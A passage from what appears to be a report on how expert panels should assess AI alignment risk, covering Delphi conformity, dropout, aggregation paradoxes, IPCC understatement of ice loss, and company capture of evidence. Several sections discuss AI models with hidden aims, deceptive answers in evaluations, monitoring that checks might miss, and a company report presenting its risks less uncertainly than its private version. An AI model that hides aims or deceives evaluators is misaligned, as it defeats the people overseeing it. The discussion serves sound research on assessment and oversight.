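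The choice of steps can also change the answer. If someone splits an 80% step in two and assigns 80% to each half, the combined probability falls to 64% without any new evidence. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while worried participants argued that survival would require many things to go right. Risk modellers have no agreed way to choose between such framings, and Jackson and colleagues include the structure of risk models among the field's open questions. A panel should therefore let experts revise the steps before they estimate any probabilities, and publish the rival versions if they can't agree on one.

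## Does seeking consensus hide disagreement?

A panel that publishes rival versions of an argument makes its disagreement visible. Organisers who want a single answer often obscure it, and their report can then show more agreement than the contributors feel. Members may change their minds under social pressure, dissenters may stay silent or leave, or the summary may average away the remaining differences. Experiments suggest that social pressure on anonymous panellists is weaker than critics of the Delphi method feared. A careless summary can hide more disagreement, but organisers can fix it with almost no extra work.

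### Whether panels move towards the majority or the truth

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people easy questions about the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. About a third of the people's answers followed the actors. Far fewer did when one actor gave the right answer, or when people wrote their answers privately.

Delphi panellists are anonymous, but they still see what the majority thinks. Bolger and Wright (2011) argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that panellists still face pressure to agree with the majority, because they may want to fit in or may treat its view as evidence. Treating it as evidence is often sensible, but it makes the result worse when the minority is right. Bolger and Wright conclude that a panel becomes more accurate only if the members furthest from the truth change their answers the most.

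Häder (1996), in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik*, tested this on questions with known answers. Groups of 20 and 32 people, some of them first-year medical students, estimated the results of population surveys. They answered three times, and between rounds they saw their group's average and the spread of its answers. In 159 of 192 comparisons, answers moved more towards the group's previous average than towards the true value.

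That looks like conformity, but the group's error shrank in 37 of the 58 tasks and grew in the other 21. People can move towards the group's average and still become more accurate, because the average is often close to the truth. Suppose the true value is 40%, the group's average is 45%, and someone changes their answer from 20% to 44%. They have moved more towards the group than towards the truth, but their error has fallen from 20 percentage points to 4.

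Reviewers disagree about how much Delphi improves accuracy. In a 1991 review that Häder quotes, Woudenberg concluded that accuracy depends largely on things like the leader's skill and the participants' motivation, whatever the method. Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), is more favourable. Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate people's answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, but had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) later gave ten factual questions to 227 people and found no significant overall difference in accuracy among Delphi, face-to-face meetings and two other methods.

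Seeking consensus can produce agreement that isn't real. Suppose ten experts give probabilities from 10% to 50%, see that the average is 30%, and move to between 25% and 35%. The average is as accurate as before, but the panel now looks much more certain, even though the experts have learned only what the others think. In alignment, where nobody can check the forecasts that matter most, a reader could easily take the narrower range as a sign that the experts know more than they do.

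Fortunately, people don't seem to give up their opinions easily. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) asked 252 people recruited online to make ten yes-or-no forecasts about the news. After each forecast, participants saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, and two-thirds always contradicted their own. They still changed at most just over one answer in ten.

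Changes for the worse were about as common as changes for the better, so the panel's overall accuracy barely changed. But most of the original answers were right, so people with wrong answers were probably more likely to change them. For example, if 350 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 50 change in each direction, 14% of the wrong answers change and 8% of the right ones. The reasons may therefore have had some effect beyond the influence of majority opinion. However, participants could only answer yes or no, so the experiment can't show whether they would have shifted a probability from 20% to 30%, for instance.

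Participants change their responses more in panels with discussion, though not always towards agreement. Khodyakov and Chen, in *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, looked at 1,846 cases in which a participant could change a response. Participants moved towards the consensus in 28% of them and away from it in 19%. Two-fifths of the changes were therefore away from the consensus, which would be hard to explain if conformity were the main cause.

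The IPCC's author teams have less protection from group pressure than a Delphi panel, since they meet in person for a week at a time and everyone knows who said what. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn them that a group tends to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so the ranges it reports may be too narrow. They add that people can stay too close to earlier versions of a finding. An annual alignment assessment would be especially prone to this, because its authors would probably start from last year's text while the evidence changes within months.

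### Members who stay silent or leave

A member who privately disagrees may say nothing. Bolger and colleagues cite research in which groups mostly discussed information everyone already had, and members failed to share what only they knew. An alignment panel could miss a lot of information this way, because a company employee may be the only member who has seen a particular test result.

Anonymity makes it easier to speak, but Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) point out in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* that panellists may still endorse statements because they sound professionally appropriate, or defer to authority if they can see where the others work. For example, an anonymous comment on whether a safety test works could carry extra weight if it is labelled "researcher at a frontier AI company".

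Some dissenters leave the panel altogether. *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, by Belton, Wright and colleagues, cites evidence that people with dissenting views are more likely to drop out of panels that lose many members. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a review of medical studies, says only that they may be. The evidence is thin, partly because organisers seldom report clearly who left, as Nasa and colleagues complain.

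Uneven dropout could be enough to produce an apparent consensus. Suppose 70 of 100 panellists accept a statement and 30 reject it. If 10% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents leave before the final round, 63 supporters and 18 opponents remain. Support rises from 70% to 78% without anyone changing their mind, which is enough to pass a 75% threshold for consensus.

Losses of that size are common. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for medical researchers, describes a study that lost 15% of its professionals and 17% of its patients between two rounds. The Delphi study of AI risks went from 272 experts to 214, a loss of 21%. Its organisers could check for this bias by comparing the first-round answers of the 58 who left with those of the 214 who stayed. Any alignment panel should publish a comparison like this.

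### How a summary can erase a dispute

Even if everyone answers honestly and stays to the end, the summary can hide a dispute. Suppose half of a 20-person panel puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other half puts it at 60%. The mean and median are both 31%, an estimate nobody on the panel gave. If one more person joins either camp, the median jumps to that camp's estimate. Another common method, averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, gives about 15%.

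Someone who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right should use the mean and act as if the chance were 31%. But they would also need to know that the panel is split to judge what further research is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a harm worth $100 million. At 31%, buying the safeguard is clearly right. If an experiment could first show which camp is correct, the buyer could skip the safeguard at 2%, accepting an expected loss of $2 million, and buy it at 60%. The average cost would fall from $10 million to $6 million, so the experiment would be worth up to $4 million. If every panelist had said 31%, the buyer would have no reason to pay for the experiment.

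A different problem appears when an argument has several premises. Imagine that three experts consider a particular model and vote on two premises and the conclusion that follows if both are true:

| | The model has a hidden aim | The developers' checks would miss such an aim | The developers will release a model with an undetected hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
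| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each expert's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond simple majority voting. No method that treats all members and all propositions alike can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements for every combination of consistent individual views.

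The dilemma could arise unnoticed in an assessment. If one chapter reported that most experts expect hidden aims and another that most experts expect the checks to fail, readers would naturally infer that most experts expect the release of a model with an undetected aim, even though two of the three experts reject that conclusion.

The difficulty remains when experts give probabilities. Suppose each "yes" about a premise becomes 90% and each "no" becomes 10%, with each expert's second probability assuming that the aim exists. The average for each premise is 63%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 40% chance that the conclusion is true. If each expert's two probabilities are multiplied first, the results are 81%, 9% and 9%, which average 33%. An assessment therefore has to state whether it averaged the experts' probabilities for each premise or for the conclusion, because the two methods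 can give different estimates of the risk.

The choice of rating scale can also affect whether a study finds agreement. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point scales, in which the five-point scale with a 75% cut-off produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most. A claim that alignment researchers "reached consensus" therefore means little without the scale and the cut-off.

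### Why committees speak with one voice

Some committees hide their disagreements on purpose. The US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists how much radiation people could safely receive, and the panel's 1956 report presented a consensus. The philosopher John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) describes how concerns about credibility and authority shaped the negotiation. The members "jointly accepted" a position, meaning they let it stand as the group's view without each having to believe it.

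Beatty, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, considers two motives experts might have for hiding disagreement. They may think the public is better off with a single message, as parents might hide their differences from their children. They may also fear losing their standing as experts if they argue in the open. Both motives are weak in alignment, where the disputes are already public. An official who read a unanimous report and then saw its authors contradict one another online would have good reason to distrust the next report.

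In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and Alfred Moore argued that a group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation, and that a serious minority which keeps disagreeing is a sign of quality. They proposed an alternative called "deliberative acceptance", in which the minority agrees that it had a fair hearing and accepts that the conclusion can stand as the group's, but the group openly reports that the minority still disagrees. A 40-member panel might write that 28 members endorse a sentence about loss of control, that 12 reject it, and that all 40 think the panel considered the arguments properly. Readers would learn far more from this than from the UN panel's statement of "broad, but not unilateral, agreement".

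Under the proposal, members who feel pressure to endorse a conclusion may feel the same pressure to call the process fair. A private vote on fairness would reduce that risk.

Other philosophers doubt that agreement is worth aiming for. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, argues that science has often progressed without consensus, so agreement should not be treated as the mark of progress or truth. In later work on the US National Institutes of Health's former consensus conferences, Solomon argues that they usually took place after researchers had agreed. If so, the conferences announced a consensus and did little to settle disputes. Their record therefore gives little reason to expect that a conference would settle a disputed question in alignment.

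Jacob Stegenga examined whether such conferences combine evidence well. They can consider all the available evidence and judge it by several standards, but Stegenga argued that they don't easily constrain the answer, so experts may still draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The conflicting verdicts on whether AI models recognise when they are being tested are partly an example of this.

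The philosopher Boaz Miller gives three conditions under which people can infer that a consensus rests on knowledge. The experts should mean the same things by their terms, their agreement should draw on several kinds of evidence, and they should come from varied social backgrounds, so that a shared interest or ideology is an unlikely explanation. Agreement among alignment researchers would often fall short on all three. They use "alignment" in competing senses, much of the evidence on deception comes from experiments with strong prompting, and many of the people who answer surveys belong to overlapping networks.

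Even in climate science, where a consensus is much easier to defend, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues saw a drawback to emphasizing it. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), they argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement drew attention to the central estimates and away from extreme outcomes that scientists understood less well, such as rapid loss of the ice sheets.

### What consensus is good for

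An assessment that reported every claim as disputed would also mislead people. Some claims are settled or nearly settled, and readers need to know which. For example, one panel member's objection to the word "identify" shouldn't force an official to reopen the question of whether any AI model can identify test prompts as tests.

A clear statement of agreement also makes doubt harder to manufacture. Tobacco companies spent decades trying to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled, and a few dissenting scientists were very useful to them. Someone with a stake in AI could use a published dissent the same way. The best protection is to publish how many members dissent and why, so readers can see whether the dispute divides the panel in half or involves only one person.

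Discussion aimed at agreement can also improve the answer. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), existing work groups made real sales forecasts with four techniques, including Delphi and consensus discussion. All four were more accurate than averaging the members' biased first guesses. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, but someone in a discussion may point it out.

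It is less clear whether telling the public about a consensus changes beliefs. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported that a message about the share of climate scientists who accept human-caused warming raised people's estimates of that share, and that this increase was linked to greater belief, worry and support for action. Dan Kahan reanalysed the data and objected that belief in climate change and support for action did not differ significantly between people who saw the message and people who didn't. In a 2024 test with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, the message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement and slightly increased belief and worry, but had no direct effect on support for public action.

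The most reliable benefit is therefore a modest one, that people learn what experts think, and it depends on the experts agreeing. Climate scientists are nearly unanimous about the cause of warming, but alignment researchers are nowhere near that level of agreement on whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, so a similar message of consensus would be false.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

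Asch's results with private answers support Mastrandrea and colleagues' advice that authors write down their own views before any discussion. Organisers should also publish the ratings authors give at this stage, since they are the only ones that other members couldn't have influenced.

Panellists should see their own earlier answers when they revise them. In *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (2018), a randomised trial, experts who didn't see their first ratings changed their answers more often and apparently moved further towards the group. But agreement rose by the same amount in both conditions, so showing earlier answers would help only a little. The organisers of the AI risk study did this by filling in participants' previous answers.

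Organisers can show panellists individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments, according to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015). Bolger and Wright recommend detailed reasons because they indicate the truth better than the number of panellists who hold each view. But participants in the 2023 experiment also saw reasons and gained nothing overall. The best argument for collecting reasons is that readers of the final report need them. The burden on panellists is tolerable, since Belton and colleagues found no sign that they felt overloaded by reasons in groups of up to 19.

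Showing participants each group's answers separately can increase agreement between the groups. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016), patients and health professionals rated which items were essential to measure or discuss in three areas of surgery. Some participants saw only their own group's scores, while others saw both groups' scores side by side. Patients and professionals who saw both groups' scores agreed on which items to keep 74–94% of the time, compared with 65–82% for those who saw only their own group's scores.

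An alignment panel could use the same format to show separately what interpretability researchers and other specialists think of interpretability. A single average would conceal the difference between them. But the trials suggest that seeing this difference may lead people to bring their views closer together, for good reasons or bad, so the organisers would need to publish the difference measured before the feedback.

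**Published distributions.** We don't need an experiment to know that a histogram would show a panel split between 2% and 60%. Nasa and colleagues want organisers to report disagreement as rigorously as consensus, and publishing histograms is the easiest way to do it. Separate histograms wouldn't reveal the discursive dilemma, though, because they don't show how each expert's answers combine. To reveal it, organisers would have to publish each anonymous expert's answers as a linked set, or at least ask about the conclusion as well as the premises. In a panel of a dozen people, a linked set might identify someone, so the organisers should get consent first.

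**Signed minority statements** have the least direct evidence behind them, but there is some reason to think real dissent is useful. *Disagreement and the Ethics of Belief* cites a 2002 study in which groups with genuine disagreement did better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Asch's participants found it much easier to resist the majority when one other person did. A panel member who knows that two colleagues plan to publish a dissent may therefore be more willing to join them.

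A useful dissenting statement would identify the sentence it rejects, unlike the Irish complaint about the interim report's tone, and say what result would change the signatories' minds. The panel could require at least two or three signatories, so that one persistent member couldn't make a settled finding look disputed, and it could publish the majority's reply alongside. Some company employees won't be free to sign, so the report should also give the anonymous vote on the disputed sentence. If three people sign but eleven voted against the sentence, readers will know that more people disagree with it than signed.

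## Do assessments understate severe outcomes?

Dissenting statements can't correct a bias that nearly every panel member shares. Some critics of climate assessment think scientists share a bias against alarming conclusions, while others accuse them of exaggerating. The record suggests that climate assessors have understated some dangers, mostly ones they had no good way to model, but have been broadly accurate about temperature.

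### Erring on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that scientists "err on the side of least drama". They drew on published comparisons between IPCC projections and what happened later. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. In 2007 the Arctic lost more summer sea ice than in the panel's worst case. The panel's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

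These comparisons are less conclusive than they look. They cover only a few quantities, and several reuse much of the same data. The panel's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than occurred. Even the miss on sea level depended partly on which number people looked at. The actual rise followed the upper edge of the widest range in the 2001 report, so a coastal planner who had prepared for that whole range would have been ready.

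Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern to scientific norms of restraint and dispassion, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. Scientists also fear raising a false alarm more than making other errors, so their mistakes tend toward understatement. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of spreading panic, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did form in 2011.

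Two ozone scientists told the researchers that climate assessments had played down the worst cases. One of them, Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, thought authors often published estimates that were less severe than their best guesses. Political pressure may have contributed, but Brysse and colleagues point out that geologists also resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry had a stake in that debate. This example is weaker than it seems, because the meteorite theory was new as well as dramatic, and scientists are usually slow to accept new theories of any kind.

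### How the 2007 report left out the ice

The IPCC's 2007 report is the best-known case. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the IPCC considered a large loss of Antarctic ice this century improbable in all of its first three reports. Then researchers saw parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than their models allowed. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged in its technical summary that no models yet existed for key processes that could cause rapid ice loss.

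According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors had four options. They could have used the old models with warnings attached, presented several rough estimates, or published their total as a probable minimum. They chose the fourth option, calculating the contributions they understood and assuming that the ice would keep flowing at its recent rate. They rejected the rough estimates partly because the research behind them was too new to have passed peer review.

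The IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, across six emissions scenarios. This range covered the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers, snowfall and melting on the surface of the ice sheets, and about 3.5 cm for ice flow at its recent rate. The chapter on projections also considered what would happen if the ice flow changed. If its recent speed-up died away, the sea would rise 2 cm less. If the speed-up grew with the temperature, the upper end of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher. The IPCC said it could not judge how likely any of these possibilities was. But assuming a constant flow was not a neutral choice, because it could understate the rise by much more than it could overstate it.

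The summary for policymakers did warn, in the heading of its table, that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and its text said that larger rises were possible. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation, wrote on the blog RealClimate (2007) that the delegation had tried to make this clearer by proposing to remove ice flow from the range altogether. This would have lowered the numbers slightly but shown exactly what they covered. Nobody supported the proposal, and one reason the authors gave was that they couldn't recalculate the range quickly.

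Many readers took the new range as good news. Some articles reported that the panel had cut its highest projection from 88 cm to 59 cm, although only the older figure allowed for uncertainty about the ice. Three years later, Pravettoni (2010) still wrote in *Global sea-level rise* that, according to the panel, the sea "will" rise by 18 to 59 cm, though the next sentence mentioned the omission. More specialised readers did better, and in 2009 British experts used the panel's warning when they developed a high-end scenario for contingency planning.

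O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, found that the panel's 2007 authors were less certain about West Antarctica than earlier authors had been, partly because of new information and partly because of how the panel selected its writing groups and how those groups worked together. In 2001 the panel had called a major loss of ice this century "very unlikely", and the 2007 authors withdrew that reassurance. This made the text more worrying than before, even though the range that people quoted looked less worrying.

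In 2013 the IPCC gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise and added that a partial collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by up to several tenths of a metre more. It repeated this caveat in the text and under the main tables. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these figures without help from an IPCC author. Four of them gave the likely range a 90% probability, although the IPCC had meant about two-thirds. Only one of the five cited the caveat as a reason to consider a higher rise.

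The IPCC's 2021 report gave numerical estimates for the poorly understood processes and showed these "low confidence" projections beside the better-supported ones. The main sea-level graph in its summary shows the high-end projection as a dashed line. The report also stated that a rise approaching two metres by 2100, under very high emissions, "cannot be ruled out".

### When the panel got it right or went too far

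The panel has overstated dangers too. Its 2007 report on impacts said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, not from peer-reviewed research, and in January 2010 the panel acknowledged that the claim was poorly substantiated. Scientific restraint therefore can't be relied on to prevent false alarms, though one badly checked source doesn't show that the panel tends to exaggerate.

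In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that people often presented a very high emissions scenario as "business as usual" when it had become improbable. This objection also affects sea level projections. The 2021 report gives low-confidence ice projections for only two scenarios, one with low emissions and one with very high emissions, because there was too little research to cover others. Kopp and colleagues say that current policies would lead to emissions well below the very high scenario, so the most alarming projection depends on an unlikely condition. Brysse and colleagues had counted rapidly rising emissions as another sign of underestimation, and that evidence looks weaker now.

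Some extreme estimates have since come down. A US government task force lowered its highest sea-level scenario for 2100 from 2.5 to 2.0 metres after the 2021 report. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024) describes a modelling study that found a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier this century highly unlikely. One study can't settle the matter, but better evidence evidently doesn't always make the outlook worse.

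Temperature projections have held up well. When an opinion article claimed that scientists had got climate change badly wrong, the climate researcher Alexis Berg replied on Science Feedback that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Brysse and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 25 years of warming matched the models' projections.

This success suggests that the bias isn't general. Rapid warming is as dramatic as a rising sea, so if restraint lowered every estimate, it should have lowered the temperature projections too. The underestimates mostly involve ice sheets, sea ice and permafrost, which the models represented badly or not at all. Restraint probably matters most where the evidence leaves authors a choice, and they tend to choose what they can calculate.

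This is a problem for an alignment assessment because a bias that affects only the poorly understood processes is harder to correct than a general bias, which readers could offset by adding a margin to every estimate. How often a model fails a given test is a bit like thermal expansion, because researchers can measure it and extrapolate. Whether training will give future systems hidden aims is more like the flow of the ice sheets in 2007, which was poorly understood.

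### Missed dangers and false alarms

Even authors with no bias towards restraint will miss some dangers if they require strong evidence before reporting one. Suppose evaluators consider a model dangerous if it deceives users 4% of the time and acceptable if it does so 1% of the time. One model in ten is dangerous, and the rest are acceptable. The evaluators test each model on 100 independent prompts and must decide how many deceptive answers justify reporting a danger.

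| Deceptive answers required | Acceptable models reported as dangerous | Dangerous models missed | Average cost per model if each error costs $1 million | Average cost per model if a missed danger costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 9% | $247,000 | $325,000 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 23% | $95,000 | $304,000 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 43% | $59,000 | $446,000 |

Many scientists try to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. Evaluators who did so here would require four deceptive answers and miss 43% of the dangerous models. Of the three rules, this one does the least harm if both errors are equally bad, but the most if missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The test results can't show which weighting is right. Evaluators who follow the 5% convention are therefore still choosing a weighting, even if they think they are only being rigorous.

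More evidence reduces both errors. With 1,000 prompts and a threshold of 20 deceptive answers, the evaluators would make each kind of error less than 1% of the time. But nobody can run extra tests on systems that don't exist yet, so assessors still have to trade one error against the other.

Requiring strong evidence for claims of safety would have the opposite effect, with evaluators missing fewer dangers but raising more false alarms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes one such claim, that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". An assessment that applied a stricter standard to warnings than to reassurances would understate the danger, even if every sentence in it were defensible.

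### Which way alignment would lean

Slow publication would probably lead an alignment assessment to understate what AI systems can do, because if capabilities keep growing, old evidence will nearly always understate them. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), saw "significant leaps" in capabilities and potential risks in the year between the first two editions of the safety report. According to Mila, the UN panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first one. Specialists and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Old evidence could either understate or overstate risk, though, because safeguards may also improve.

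Requiring certainty ratings could also keep some dangers, such as future power-seeking, out of the summary. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, argues that because every key finding needs a rating, knowledge that authors can't rate doesn't count as "key".

The "evidence dilemma" pushes in the same direction. In its announcement of the UN panel's first report, the United Nations explained that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. UN India's *AI explained* similarly warns that the technology may have moved on before regulators have enough data. Bengio and colleagues noted that acting too early also has risks.

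The dilemma is about when to act, but assessors can easily apply it to what they report, which needs a different standard of evidence. A government might want strong evidence before it bans a training method, but much weaker evidence would justify paying for an experiment. If assessors don't mention a danger until the evidence is clear, officials lose the chance to take such inexpensive precautions.

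The choice of panel members could instead lead an alignment assessment to overstate severe outcomes, since many people enter the field because AI worries them. Someone who has spent a career warning about catastrophe may be more afraid of missing a real one than of the embarrassment of a false alarm, which a climate scientist may fear. Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough, but an alignment panel could expect criticism both for understating risks and for overstating them.

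Some warnings also sound stronger than they are. In the UN announcement, Bengio said that science "cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but few technologies could meet that standard, and an official can't tell from the statement whether the probability is one in ten or one in a million.

An alignment assessment's findings from published evidence would therefore probably understate the dangers that are hardest to test, while its members' own probabilities of catastrophe might be too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check the probabilities against. This is another reason to report the evidence and the members' beliefs separately.

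### Remedies

**An assessment should report the extremes as numbers.** Mastrandrea and colleagues already ask for this where possible, because a small chance of a very large harm can matter more than the central estimate. The 2013 caveat suggests that a sentence isn't enough, even under the main table. But readers can also take a number as more certain than it is. When Maryland's advisers prepared sea-level projections, they moved the less certain ones from a table to the text because they feared that readers would give both sets equal weight. The dashed line in the 2021 report is a reasonable compromise, though Kopp and colleagues, who have all taken part in the IPCC's work, say that the line's effect on planners still needs study.

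Readers also need to know which figure suits their decision. California's 2018 guidance recommended a fairly high projection for projects with little at stake and an extreme scenario for those that could least tolerate a mistake. An alignment panel could likewise recommend a fairly high projection to a company that wants to release a writing assistant and an extreme scenario to a government considering whether to let an AI system control part of a power grid.

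**An assessment can state what would follow if the disputed event happened.** In 2021, the IPCC expressed medium confidence that a major system of Atlantic currents would not collapse abruptly before 2100. It added that a collapse would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather. Readers could see how serious a collapse would be without having to believe it would happen. An alignment panel could present its conditional claims about power-seeking the same way. Readers may forget the "if", as they often did with the very high emissions scenario, so the panel should put its rating of the condition in the same sentence or table as the claim.

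**Grave outcomes should have their own section.** The IPCC's 2021 report includes a "storyline" for rapid ice loss, a short account of the physical events that would have to occur together. This format would suit the hidden-aim threat model, because readers could see each step and the evidence for it. However, an alignment panel shouldn't copy the IPCC's label, "low-likelihood, high-impact", which covers outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known". A low probability is very different from an unknown one, and calling an AI catastrophe "low-likelihood" because nobody can estimate its probability would take the sceptics' side in the dispute.

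**Each finding should make clear which error it guards against.** Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors that they can word a finding to avoid either false alarms or missed dangers, and that the choice affects which information they emphasise. An alignment panel could publish both versions. If the evidence supported them, it might write that "no published study shows that a model in public use has a hidden aim" and that "current tests would probably miss such an aim if a model had one". An official who read only the first statement might decide that no action was needed, but one who read both would have a reason to pay for better tests.

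## Who could capture an assessment, and what would prevent it?

An assessment is captured when someone with a stake in the result controls its members, questions, evidence or wording. Money can buy influence over all four. A company selling a model, for example, would like an assessment to publish some statements without others. The best-documented attempts at capture come from climate science, and most involve governments. In alignment, the greater danger is probably that AI companies own so much of the evidence.

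### Choosing the members

In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the US could have the IPCC's chair, the scientist Robert Watson, replaced. The US government later backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49 in April 2002. If the aim was to soften the panel's conclusions, it failed, because under Pachauri the panel called the warming of the climate "unequivocal" in 2007. An IPCC chair has limited power over hundreds of authors. The chair of the International AI Safety Report has much more power, including the final say on wording, so the choice of chair matters more there.

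According to the UN, states negotiated the rules for its AI panel. In the founding resolution, they asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and barred UN staff. Individuals could also apply through an open call. The Secretary-General put forward 40 of more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

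The cap stops one country or company from packing the panel, but it doesn't stop a school of thought from doing so, because its members may come from 20 countries. The critic of the Summit survey worried about this kind of capture. Holding a single vote on the full list makes it hard for one state to block an individual scientist, but it gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the list.

### Setting the questions

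The same resolution limits the UN panel to non-military uses of AI. Governments may have good reasons to discuss weapons elsewhere. But if a member thinks loss of control is most likely to begin with AI in military command systems, the panel can't properly assess that threat model, however independent its members are.

Companies can narrow a question too. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, objected that Anthropic had overlooked what could happen before full automation. A model that greatly speeds up AI research while people still do part of the work could also be dangerous.

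METR also criticized the evidence. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Outside review worked here as a safeguard on the question. By November METR had published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

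Funders can influence questions before anyone answers them, for instance by reviewing a study's design, as the bank that paid for the AI risk Delphi did.

### Evidence that only the companies hold

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of that rating, which METR formed after reading the company's internal version of the report.

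Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessment that relied on the public version would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly.

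The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, the company said the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

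The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which made the company look safer. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Calibrated language can't prevent this problem if only the company sees the numbers it is based on.

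An assessment that accepts only published research, as the climate panel mostly does, would miss all of this. If an assessment accepts private evidence, readers have to trust whoever saw it, so the terms on which outsiders get access are very important.

### What outside assessors may publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were getting employee-like access. The company explained that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. OpenAI made agreements with four assessors the following month, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably:

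| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report only | Employee-like | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Can the company stop publication? | Yes, though it didn't | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| What the company can remove | Any part of the review | Non-public information | Confidential information |

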